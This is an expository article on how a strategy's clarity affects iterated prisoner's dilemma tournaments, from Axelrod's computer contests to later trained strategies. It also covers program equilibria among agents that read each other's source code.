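# Clear strategies in repeated games and easily verified code in transparent agents

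## What are a clear strategy and a readable program?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it as a standard model of why cooperation is hard. In two lines of work on the game, the outcome depends on how well one player understands the other. In the first, the same two players meet many times and learn about each other from their moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in the 1980s that a strategy benefits from being easy to recognise from its moves. In the second, the players hand their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting, which makes cooperation possible even if the players meet only once.

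### One round

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that the game is usually attributed to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is called cooperating, because it helps the other prisoner, and confessing is called defecting.

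Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, put numbers on the four outcomes. In each cell below, the row player's points come first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, Row gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns Row more points either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Over a longer series, taking turns exploiting each other would give each player an average of 2.5 points per round, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

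In Axelrod's setup, neither player can make a binding commitment to a strategy, be sure of the other's next move, or see how the other treats third parties. Each can learn about the other only from their interactions so far.

### Many rounds

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the game many times and can respond to earlier moves. In theory, they will cooperate only if they do not know which round is last. If they do know, both defect in the last round because it cannot affect later ones. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start.

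Axelrod wrote *w* for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. The next round may count for less because players care less about later payoffs or because they may never meet again. If only the second reason applies, *w* is the probability that another round follows. Receiving 1 point every round is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − *w*). If *w* is 0.9, continued mutual defection, at 1 point per round, is worth 10 points, and continued mutual cooperation, at 3 points per round, is worth 30.

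A strategy is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Tit for tat, one of the shortest, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, and he credited its success partly to its clarity, meaning how easily an opponent can recognise a strategy from its moves. In an article version of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he wrote that clarity lets the other player "recognize and adapt to your pattern of action".

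An opponent who has recognised tit for tat has good reason to cooperate with it. At *w* = 0.9, a player who always cooperates scores 30. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. A player who alternates, defecting first, gets 5 in every other round, for a total of about 26.3. No other pattern needs checking, because tit for tat's response depends only on the opponent's previous move. With these payoffs, steady cooperation beats both alternatives whenever *w* is above two thirds.

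A player needs to recognise its opponent's strategy because the best reply depends on it. Axelrod proved that when *w* is high enough, no strategy is best independent of the other player's strategy. His proof uses two opponents. One always defects, and the best reply is to do the same. The other uses permanent retaliation, which means it cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, so the best reply is never to defect. Even the best opening move depends on which opponent the player faces, and the player has no evidence of that before it moves.

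Learning an opponent's strategy can lose a player points. Against a permanent defector, a player who cooperates in the first round and defects from then on earns 9 points, compared with 10 for defecting throughout. Telling cooperative strategies apart can lose far more. Tit for tat, permanent retaliation and unconditional cooperation all behave identically towards a player who always cooperates, so the only test is to defect. A player has reason to test, because exploiting an unconditional cooperator yields 5 points a round, or 50 in all. Against tit for tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates earns 5, then 0, then 3 a round, for a total of 29.3, which is 0.7 less than cooperating throughout. Against permanent retaliation, the same test leaves the player with at most 14 points instead of 30.

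A player's moves also can't show what their strategy prescribes for situations that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a strategy that defects unless the other player cooperated at, say, the fifteenth opportunity. Against a permanent defector, this strategy produces the same moves as permanent defection.

### Programs that read each other

A program game, also called an open-source game, lifts the restrictions that Axelrod imposed. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. The underlying game can still be a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, took the basic idea from the computer pioneer John von Neumann that a program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that the same program or another one can read and compare with other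 files. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also consider human institutions, as when one company reads another's bylaws.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write run(*p* ‖ *q*) for the action that program *p* takes when its input is program *q*. If the players submit *p* and *q*, they play run(*p* ‖ *q*) and run(*q* ‖ *p*) and receive the prisoner's dilemma payoffs for those moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. This means that the first player's payoff satisfies *U*₁(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*′, *q*) for every alternative program *p*′, and the matching condition holds for the second player.

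The programs must halt, which Tennenholtz guaranteed by allowing only programs without loops. This requirement also resolves an old puzzle about players who can see each other's intentions. If one player intends to do the same as the other, and the other intends to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. Two programs that always halt avoid this problem because each one is a procedure that produces a move.

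Three very small programs show what changes when a program can read the other player's code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, and both ignore their input. CliqueBot compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues named it in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. They trace the idea to papers by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz rediscovered it.

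CliqueBot can get its own source code by quining, a standard programming technique in which a program reconstructs its code from a partial description that it carries. The program therefore doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Tennenholtz's version doesn't need quining, because the program has access to both players' files and checks whether they match.

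The next table gives the points that a player gets by submitting the program on the left against the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Two CliqueBots get 3 points each, and they form a program equilibrium. If one player submits CliqueBot and the other submits any different program, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects. The other program then earns 0 if it cooperates, 1 if it defects, and something in between if it randomises. A player who switches away from CliqueBot therefore earns at most 1 point, compared with 3 for keeping it. This is true for every possible program, and proving it doesn't require understanding what the other program does.

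The argument that defection dominates doesn't carry over to program games, because it compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. In a program game, a player who switches programs may also change the other player's move, and switching away from CliqueBot always does so when the opponent is a CliqueBot. The payoffs are still those of the prisoner's dilemma, but the players choose programs instead of moves.

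CliqueBot is also unexploitable, in LaVictoire and colleagues' sense that no program can defect against it while it cooperates. It belongs to the larger family of conditional cooperators, strategies and programs that cooperate only with opponents that meet some test, and tit for tat belongs there as well. (CliqueBot's own test is a brittle one, since a stray space in the other program's text is enough to fail it.)

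Readable code makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, because no program scores more than 1 against one that always defects. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can deliver any payoffs the players could reach through ordinary, possibly randomised, play of the underlying game, provided that each gets at least what the other cannot prevent it from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point, so unequal equilibria are possible too. One player might always cooperate and the other only half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4, and a pair of programs that punish any change of text would enforce this arrangement. A similar, older result for repeated games, known as a folk theorem, depends on long-term interaction, whereas reading code can support such bargains in a single round.

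### Learning from moves and learning from code

An opponent of tit for tat needs several rounds to infer the rule from what it sees, whereas an opponent of CliqueBot can read the whole rule before anyone moves, including parts that may never come into play, but needs computation to do so. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) models the effect of computation time by multiplying a player's payoff by δ*ᵗ* when its program runs for *t* steps, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the technology of the day. The factor δ plays the same role for computing steps as *w* does for rounds. With the payoffs used here, a CliqueBot could spend roughly 1.1 trillion steps on reading before its 3 points shrank to the 1 point that a DefectBot gets almost at once, and comparing two files takes far fewer steps than that.

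Other kinds of reading can take far longer. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when a certain thousand-digit number has an even number of prime factors. An opponent can read the whole rule and might still have no practical way to find out what the program will do. A program could instead run its opponent to see what happens, but if both programs try this, each waits for the other and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a program for the one-shot game that copies its opponent much as tit for tat does. DupocBot, another conditional cooperator, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

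Legibility is how easily one agent can establish what another will do. Axelrod's clarity is legibility through moves. Verification effort is the time, computation or proof length that another agent needs to establish a stated property of a program, such as "it will cooperate with me". Publishing the code removes the need to infer a rule from behaviour, but it does not by itself make verification easy. Axelrod thought that tit for tat's opponents could work out within a few rounds what they were facing and that cooperating with it was their best course. To be as easy to rely on, a program might have to be short, simple to analyse or already familiar to everyone who meets it, or it might be as long and intricate as its author liked, provided it came with a proof that others could check.

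## Why did Axelrod credit tit for tat's success to clarity?

Axelrod's belief in clarity came from two computer tournaments he ran around 1980. He had found little research on how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well, since most laboratory subjects were new to the game. He therefore asked people who had studied it to write programs, and played the programs against each other.

### The two tournaments

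For the first tournament, Axelrod received fourteen programs from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, a program that chose each move by coin flip. A match lasted 200 rounds, so steady mutual cooperation was worth 600 points and steady mutual defection 200. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, which won with an average of 504 points and was the shortest entry, at four statements of code. A 41-statement program by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.

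Axelrod then circulated a detailed analysis of the results and called for entries to a second tournament, which he reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants, most of them computer hobbyists, could design their programs around the lessons of the first tournament, and each knew that the others had received the same analysis. They no longer knew how long a match would last, because the rules gave every round a 0.00346 chance of being the last (*w* = 0.99654). In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pair.

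Anyone could submit any program, including someone else's, but only Rapoport entered tit for tat. It won again with 434.7 points, less than one point ahead of the runner-up. Unbroken cooperation would have scored 453 points. Knight, Campbell and colleagues ran the surviving code 25,000 times for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), and tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs.

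Axelrod attributed tit for tat's two victories to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Nice means that it is never the first to defect, retaliatory means that it answers an unprovoked defection at once, and forgiving means that it returns to cooperation after a single punishment.

The tournament scores provide direct evidence about niceness, retaliation and forgiveness. In the first tournament, the eight nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. In the second, niceness correlated at 0.58 with the final score. The case for retaliation comes from tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. It would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second it came 24th, partly because an entry called TESTER exploited it and avoided punishment by never defecting twice in a row. The evidence on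 forgiveness comes from the permanent retaliation strategy submitted by the economist James Friedman, which finished seventh of the eight nice entries in the first tournament and 52nd in the second. For clarity, Axelrod relied mainly on an argument about what an opponent would do once it understood tit for tat.

### From recognition to cooperation

For clarity to explain tit for tat's success, opponents must be alert to the possibility of meeting it, recognise it easily, and then easily see that exploiting it won't benefit them. Axelrod thought that all three conditions held. Tit for tat answers each defection with one defection, and a player who notices this simple pattern can predict its next response.

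That prediction makes cooperation worthwhile only if *w* is high enough. Against tit for tat, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) in total and permanent defection earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is no better once *w* reaches 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − *w*²). Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only when 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, which gives the threshold of two thirds. The next table gives the totals for three values of *w*.

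| Reply to tit for tat | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 4.3 | 7.5 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 5.4 | 6.5 | 14 |
| **Alternate, defecting first** | 5.5 | 7.8 | 26.3 |

When *w* is 0.6, an opponent who recognises tit for tat does best by defecting every other round. Clarity therefore encourages cooperation only if the future matters enough, and otherwise makes tit for tat easier to exploit. In the second tournament, *w* was far above the level needed for cooperation.

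Axelrod compared this with playing against someone whose moves look random. Suppose the opponent cooperates half the time, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns the player 5 or 1 points with equal chances, an average of 3 a round, while cooperating earns 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. Because the player's choice doesn't affect the opponent's later moves, defection is the best reply in every round, and it leaves the opponent with an average of half a point.

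Axelrod argued that some tournament entries used probabilistic rules so complex that other programs could not tell them from pure chance, and he warned that "too much complexity can appear to be total chaos". An opponent that sees no connection between its own moves and the replies has no incentive to cooperate. He thought people ran the same risk even when they could explain themselves, because a very complicated reason may sound made up for the occasion.

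This point was part of Axelrod's broader advice, "don't be too clever", which he aimed mainly at maximising programs that treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can rely on past weather, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the other player does react, so a program that defects to gather information may provoke the hostility it then records.

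In chess, one side's loss is the other's gain, so a player benefits from hiding its plans and confusing its opponent into mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain from cooperating, and a player who keeps the opponent guessing may lose the cooperation it needs. Complexity also seemed to help in chess but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Johann Joss, a mathematician who entered both kinds of tournament, wrote the simplest program in the Second World Computer Chess Championships, and it came last.

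### An entry that modelled its opponent

Axelrod's argument is about an opponent that learns, but the tournament entries were fixed programs. Many were variations on tit for tat that reacted to the last few moves. Such a program cooperates with tit for tat because tit for tat has just answered its cooperation with cooperation, and it would do so whether or not tit for tat's rule was easy to recognise. Within a match, being recognisable could help tit for tat only against an entry that drew conclusions about its opponent and changed its play accordingly.

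A good example from the first tournament is DOWNING, named after its author, Leslie Downing. It kept a running estimate of *p*, the probability that the opponent cooperates after DOWNING cooperates, and of *q*, the probability that the opponent cooperates after DOWNING defects. It then chose whatever would earn most in the long run if those estimates were right. With the tournament's payoffs, steady cooperation earns 3*p* a round, steady defection earns 1 + 4*q*, and alternation earns the average of 1 + 4*p* and 3*q*. For tit for tat, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so cooperation earns 3, alternation 2.5 and defection 1. For a coin-flipper, both are one half, so defection earns most.

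DOWNING began with both estimates at one half, so it treated every new opponent as if it moved at random, and defected in the first two rounds. Many entries punished it for this, and what happened next depended on whether DOWNING could learn from the pattern of their punishments. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Tit for tat got 597 points from its matches with DOWNING and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got 601, both close to the 600 for unbroken cooperation. The other six nice entries got between 158 and 309. Permanent retaliation got 207 because it never cooperated again after DOWNING's opening defections, so both of DOWNING's estimates fell towards zero and defection looked like the right reply.

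These matches decided the tournament. Without DOWNING's column, the recalculated averages put Rudy Nydegger's 23-statement program first with about 509 points and tit for tat second with about 498. This is the best support either tournament offers for Axelrod's argument, because a program designed to learn how its opponent responded learned that cooperating with tit for tat earned it more points, and the points tit for tat gained from that cooperation put it in first place.

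DOWNING could detect responsiveness, however, and a program did not need to be simple to show it. Tideman and Chieruzzi's 41-statement program scored slightly higher with DOWNING than the four-statement tit for tat did, while Morton Davis's six-statement program scored only 194. DOWNING finished tenth because of its starting assumption, not its cleverness. Axelrod calculated that if it had started by assuming that others were responsive, it would have averaged 542 points and won easily.

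### Opponent models in the second tournament

Three versions of DOWNING with the more hopeful assumption finished 38th, 40th and 42nd in the second tournament. TESTER exploited all three. It defected in the first round and, if its opponent did not retaliate, then defected every other round. The three programs calculated that they should keep cooperating with an opponent that cooperated slightly more than half the time. Tit for tat, which did not model its opponent, defected in the second round, and TESTER then cooperated and played tit for tat for the rest of the match.

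Jonathan Pinkley's REVISED STATE TRANSITION used a more elaborate model. It estimated how likely the opponent was to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and chose its moves accordingly. Because it was nice, tit for tat and every other nice entry scored the full 453 points against it. Tit for tat had no defections to answer in these matches, so it never showed its simple pattern of punishment and earned exactly what an unconditional cooperator would have.

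Axelrod also made a calculation that bears on clarity, although he intended it as a test of how robust the victory was. He found that scores against five representative entries, REVISED STATE TRANSITION among them, predicted the overall results very closely. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time multiplying by five the weight of one representative or of the remainder that the five did not explain. Tit for tat won five of the six. It lost when REVISED STATE TRANSITION counted for more, to a program by Robert Leyland that had come 49th in the real tournament. Leyland's program cooperated at first and then tested how much it could get away with, and it took 90 more points from REVISED STATE TRANSITION than tit for tat did. So in the version that gave most weight to an opponent-modelling entry, misleading the model paid better than being easy to model. (REVISED STATE TRANSITION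 contained a programming error and did not always work as Pinkley intended, so the result is suggestive at most.)

The human entrants certainly recognised tit for tat, since they had seen its rule in print and knew that it had won the first tournament. Knight and colleagues point out that many of them designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with rules like it. The average score rose from 2.10 points a round in the first tournament to 2.60 in the second. Axelrod allowed that part of tit for tat's success might come from other programs' anticipating it. Such anticipation satisfies his condition about salience, but it is an effect of familiarity. A complicated program could have had the same advantage if it had won the first tournament and its code had circulated with the results.

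Axelrod found no significant relation between a program's length and its success in either tournament, which suggests that clarity did not come from having little code. In the second tournament, the third-placed program had 77 statements and the eighth-placed had 112, while two programs of six statements finished 54th and 57th. Length is a rough measure of how easily an opponent can infer a strategy from its moves, but Axelrod reported no better one.

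### Changing the tournament

Amnon Rapoport and two colleagues later argued that tit for tat's victory in the first tournament depended on how Axelrod had set up the contest. They took the original scores and divided the fifteen programs, including RANDOM, into three groups of five in every possible way. The winner of each group went through to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 25% for the one Amnon Rapoport had written with William Stein.

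The drop is less dramatic than it sounds, because most finalists were nice programs, which cooperate with each other almost throughout. In the published table, the total scores of the eight nice entries against one another and their own copies were within about five points of each other, out of nearly 4,800. Many finals were therefore decided by a point or two, often because of small differences in how the programs played the last rounds. The reanalysis still confirms that tit for tat's lead came from its matches with programs that were not nice. DOWNING and an entry by James Graaskamp mattered most. Tit for tat scored 597 points against Graaskamp's entry, while no other nice program scored more than 433 against it.

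Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the entries by how many opponents each had outscored. Tit for tat came last with no wins, because it can never outscore its opponent. Axelrod had already considered relative scoring and argued that it changes the game. If players care only about beating each other, the contest becomes zero-sum, like chess, and permanent defection is the dominant strategy. Clarity would then be no advantage, by his own account of chess.

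The choice of payoffs is a more serious limit. Rapoport and colleagues conjectured that tit for tat might lose if a lone defector got 200 points and its victim lost 200, with 1 point each for mutual cooperation and −1 each for mutual defection. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) gives the general condition for steady cooperation to be a best reply to tit for tat, and with these payoffs it requires *w* to be at least 0.99. An opponent could recognise tit for tat perfectly and still do better by exploiting it, unless the two expected to play for a very long time.

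### Does anyone else need to understand the strategy?

In a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the economist Ken Binmore accepted only one of the four properties, retaliation, and only for two-player games. Against niceness, he cited long simulations in which strategies that open by defecting eventually took over. Against forgiveness, he cited work by Bruce Linster, who started with all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can carry out. From many starting points, the strategy of permanent retaliation made up more than half of the resulting mixture.

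His objection to clarity is that, for cooperation to evolve, a new strategy need only be able to recognise a copy of itself. Axelrod's own mathematics supports him. In a population of permanent defectors with *w* at 0.9, each earns 10 points from a match. A newcomer playing tit for tat earns 9 against a defector and 30 against another tit for tat player. If a share *s* of its matches are with its own kind, it does better than the defectors when 30*s* + 9(1 − *s*) is more than 10, which requires *s* to exceed only 1/21, or about 5%. The defectors never adapt, so it makes no difference whether they understand tit for tat. Axelrod proved that the strategies needing the smallest share are those that best distinguish their own copies from permanent defectors. A strategy could make this distinction with an opening sequence that meant nothing to other players.

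Binmore discusses how cooperation starts among copies of one strategy, whereas Axelrod discusses how a strategy can draw cooperation from different ones. In the tournaments, a program met its own copy only once in each round robin and earned most of its points against other programs, so recognizing itself would have helped very little.

Axelrod returned to permanent retaliation in 2000. He explained Linster's result by arguing that some two-state machines keep trying to cooperate however often they suffer for it, and permanent retaliation does well by exploiting them. In his second tournament, it had been the worst of the 39 nice entries, which he attributed to its inability to communicate its threat in advance. Opponents that defected once as a test learned of the punishment too late to avoid it. He gave a similar account of the learning programs. Other entries could not make sense of their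 mixtures of cooperation and defection, and sometimes responded by defecting for a while.

Of the strategies in the tournaments, permanent retaliation comes closest to testing the effect of clarity. Like tit for tat, it never defects first and retaliates promptly, and its rule can be stated in one sentence. But it also never forgives, which alone could explain its poor results. When players learn only from moves, the effects of clarity and forgiveness are hard to separate, because an opponent that learns about a strategy by defecting can use that knowledge only if the strategy is willing to cooperate again. A better experiment would keep the strategy the same and change what its opponents know, for instance by announcing permanent retaliation to half of them before the first round.

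## Do clear strategies still win iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments?

Tit for tat rarely wins the much larger tournaments that researchers can run today. Whether this counts against clarity depends on why it originally won. People often conflate the claims that simple strategies win, that recognisable strategies win, and that strategies which recognise others win. A simple strategy has a short rule and needs little memory. A recognisable strategy has what Axelrod called clarity. A strategy that recognises others adapts to what it infers about them, and its own rule may be plain or obscure.

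Later tournaments most strongly support the claim about recognising others. Simple strategies still do well but seldom win. The evidence that being recognisable helps comes mainly from strategies that identify their own copies or teammates. The large studies did not test Axelrod's claim about strangers.

### From Axelrod's field to larger ones

Most of the large studies use Axelrod-Python, an open-source library in which more than fifty contributors have coded strategies from the research literature and some of their own. Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament, then used the library to test how the result would have changed if up to four more strategies had entered. They tried every such combination of 209 other strategies with the original 63, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on how many strategies were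 added, and the added strategies won fewer than 2%.

When all 272 strategies played together, tit for tat finished outside the top sixteen. The best original entry was Otto Borufsen's 77-statement program, which fell from third in Axelrod's tournament to sixteenth. It plays much like tit for tat, but it can break cycles of retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its opponent looks random or hostile, and if so it starts defecting. Tit for tat's lead therefore depended on opponents like those in Axelrod's tournament, where programs cooperated in about 75% of rounds and most of the strong ones rewarded cooperation.

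### Strategies trained by computer

Automated training produced most of the strategies that finished above Borufsen's program. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) searched by computer for rules that scored well against more than 170 opponents.

Their most successful rule was a lookup table based on six past moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Each was either cooperation or defection, so the table lists a move for each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Training began with 40 candidate tables. The computer played them against the pool of opponents, kept the best ten, and filled the other places with altered or recombined versions. It repeated this for up to 500 generations.

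The team also trained several other kinds of strategy, including finite state machines and neural networks. A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the opponent's last move determine what it plays and which state it enters next. One of the best had 16 states, two of which it never used. The neural networks took 17 facts about the match, such as the opponent's first move and the number of defections so far, and combined them in a single layer of nodes to choose a move. A network with five nodes was enough to play well.

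Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained strategies took the first eleven places. The lookup table averaged 2.955 points a round and the best strategy designed by a person averaged 2.857, a lead of about 20 points per match, or just over 3%. Tit for tat won none of the 50,000 runs.

The leading strategies never defected first, and they cooperated with one another throughout. They gained their advantage against weaker opponents that tried defecting, by punishing them quickly and sometimes exploiting them. Recognising the opponent's type of strategy probably helped. Tables that included the opening moves generally beat tables that did not, and late in a match an opponent's opening is useful only as evidence of its type. But the trained strategies had practised against many of the opponents they met in the tournament, so some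 of this skill may be specific to the library.

The results also show that a strong strategy needs little memory. Harper and colleagues trained one that looks only at the previous round, as tit for tat does. The table gives each strategy's probability of cooperating in the next round.

| Previous round | Tit for tat | Trained one-round strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 1 | 1 |
| **It cooperated, opponent defected** | 0 | 0.52 |
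| **It defected, opponent cooperated** | 1 | 0 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0.12 |

This strategy, which is defined by four numbers, averaged 2.901 points a round, more than any human-designed strategy and only 0.054 less than the winner, a lookup table with 64 entries. It forgives about half of all unprovoked defections. But if it retaliates and the opponent keeps cooperating, it goes on defecting and collects 5 points a round, whereas tit for tat would go back to cooperating. The length of the rule therefore explains little of the gap between tit for tat and the leaders, at least against this field.

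### Accidental moves

Noise, a small chance that a player's intended move comes out as its opposite, especially hurts tit for tat. When two tit for tat players meet, a single accidental defection makes them take turns defecting. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long enough match, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, however rare the accidents are. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both had chosen their moves by coin toss. Their rules are still easy to recognise, but neither player uses what it could learn about the other.

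Harper and colleagues repeated their tournament with a 5% chance of error. The lookup table that had won without noise fell out of the top fifteen, since a player cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate probe by looking only at the last two moves. The Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), a human-designed program that had also led its class in the tournament without noise, won with an average of 2.573 points a round. Two strategies that the team had trained with noise came second and third, with 2.534 and 2.515. DBS took first place in at least three quarters of the runs, but needed about six times as much computing time as the third-placed strategy.

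DBS builds a model of its opponent's rule during the match. When a move doesn't fit the model, DBS waits a few rounds, then revises the model if the change persists and otherwise treats the move as an accident. This works because many strategies follow clear, deterministic patterns. If a tit for tat player slips once, DBS will probably forgive it, while another tit for tat player would retaliate and start a cycle of alternating defections. So DBS is good evidence that recognising opponents' strategies helps in noisy games, and it gives designers a reason to make their strategies recognisable. Harper and colleagues did not compare how clear and obscure opponents scored against DBS, which would have tested the second point.

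### Which of Axelrod's rules survive?

A single tournament has only one field of opponents, however often it is run. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the field in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. In each of roughly 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random and entered them in four tournaments: one with a fixed length of up to 200 rounds, one with noise, one in which every round had a chance of being the last, and one with both noise and random endings. This made about 45,600 tournaments in total.

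To compare tournaments of different sizes, they gave each strategy a normalised rank, from 0 for the winner to 1 for last place. The next table shows the best median rank in each kind of tournament and the median rank of the strategy in fifteenth place. For tournaments with noise or a random ending, the table covers only those in which the chance of each was at most 10%.

| Tournament | Best strategy | Its median rank | Fifteenth strategy's median rank |
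|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed length** | Evolved HMM 5, trained | 0.007 | 0.075 |
| **Noise** | DBS | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| **Random ending** | Evolved FSM 16, trained | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| **Noise and random ending** | Raider, a state machine | 0.022 | 0.115 |

Tit for tat is not in the top fifteen in any of the four rankings. No strategy came first in all of them, but a state machine that Harper's team trained with noise finished in the top four each time. The bottom row is the least certain because it is based on only 117 tournaments.

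Some very simple strategies did make these lists. Fool Me Once, which defects for good after its opponent's second defection, reached the top fifteen in fixed-length tournaments with and without noise. Permanent retaliation, which had done so badly in Axelrod's second tournament, reached the top fifteen in tournaments with random endings, also with and without noise. Each rule fits in one sentence, and both are much less forgiving than tit for tat.

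Glynatsi and colleagues then compared each strategy's behaviour with its ranks. Axelrod's advice to be nice holds up best in long matches without noise. In fixed-length tournaments, continuing to cooperate after mutual cooperation correlated at 0.50 with a better rank. His advice to reciprocate also holds up, with some adjustment. Strategies that readily cooperated after mutual defection tended to finish lower, but winners often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had taken advantage of them. They did this less when matches were likely to be short and more when there was noise.

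His advice not to be envious, meaning not to try to outscore the opponent, holds up less well. The researchers measured envy by how closely a strategy's behaviour matched that of zero-determinant strategies, many of which try to force a score higher than the opponent's. Strategies with a moderate resemblance tended to rank better. The zero-determinant strategies themselves did not reach the top, perhaps because they try to exploit everyone, including strong opponents they would do better to cooperate with.

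Glynatsi and colleagues reject the advice "don't be too clever" outright, and the success of trained strategies and DBS supports them. Their own figures suggest a more modest conclusion, that the best sophisticated strategies beat the best simple ones but adding memory to a strategy does not usually help much. In fixed-length tournaments, the share of the match that a strategy remembers correlated at only about 0.10 with a better rank.

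Glynatsi and colleagues also recommend adapting to the other entrants. In most kinds of tournament, the winner's cooperation rate was close to the average across all entrants. Tit for tat gets close to that average automatically because it copies each opponent's moves, and it rarely cooperates with a defector for more than one round. They suggest that this may explain its early victories. If so, tit for tat could have won Axelrod's tournaments without any opponent recognising its rule.

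This study did not measure how easily an opponent could predict a strategy. The closest measure is whether the strategy makes random choices, and its correlation with rank never exceeded 0.01 in absolute value. But this is a poor proxy for clarity, because a deterministic strategy can be hard to understand, and a strategy that adds a little randomness to a familiar rule can still be easy to recognise.

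### Private signals

Being recognisable has helped some strategies a great deal, but only when chosen partners recognised them. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that a team from Southampton University won a 2004 competition held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments. The rules did not allow outside communication, so the team's programs identified each other by playing a particular sequence of moves at the start of each match. According to the University of Southampton (2004), the team used coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over unreliable channels, to stop noise from garbling the signal.

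In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain that teammates who recognise one another can coordinate to raise the chance that one of them wins. If one program keeps cooperating while its teammate defects, the teammate gets 5 points a round. The pair earns less in total than if both cooperated, but only the top score wins the tournament. For example, if a quarter of a program's opponents keep cooperating while it defects, and it averages 2.4 points a round against the rest, its overall average is 3.05, more than it could get from unbroken cooperation with everyone.

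Axelrod wanted a strategy's rule to be clear to any opponent. Only teammates understood the Southampton signal, and secrecy was part of its value because an outsider who knew the sequence could have played it and received the same help from the team.

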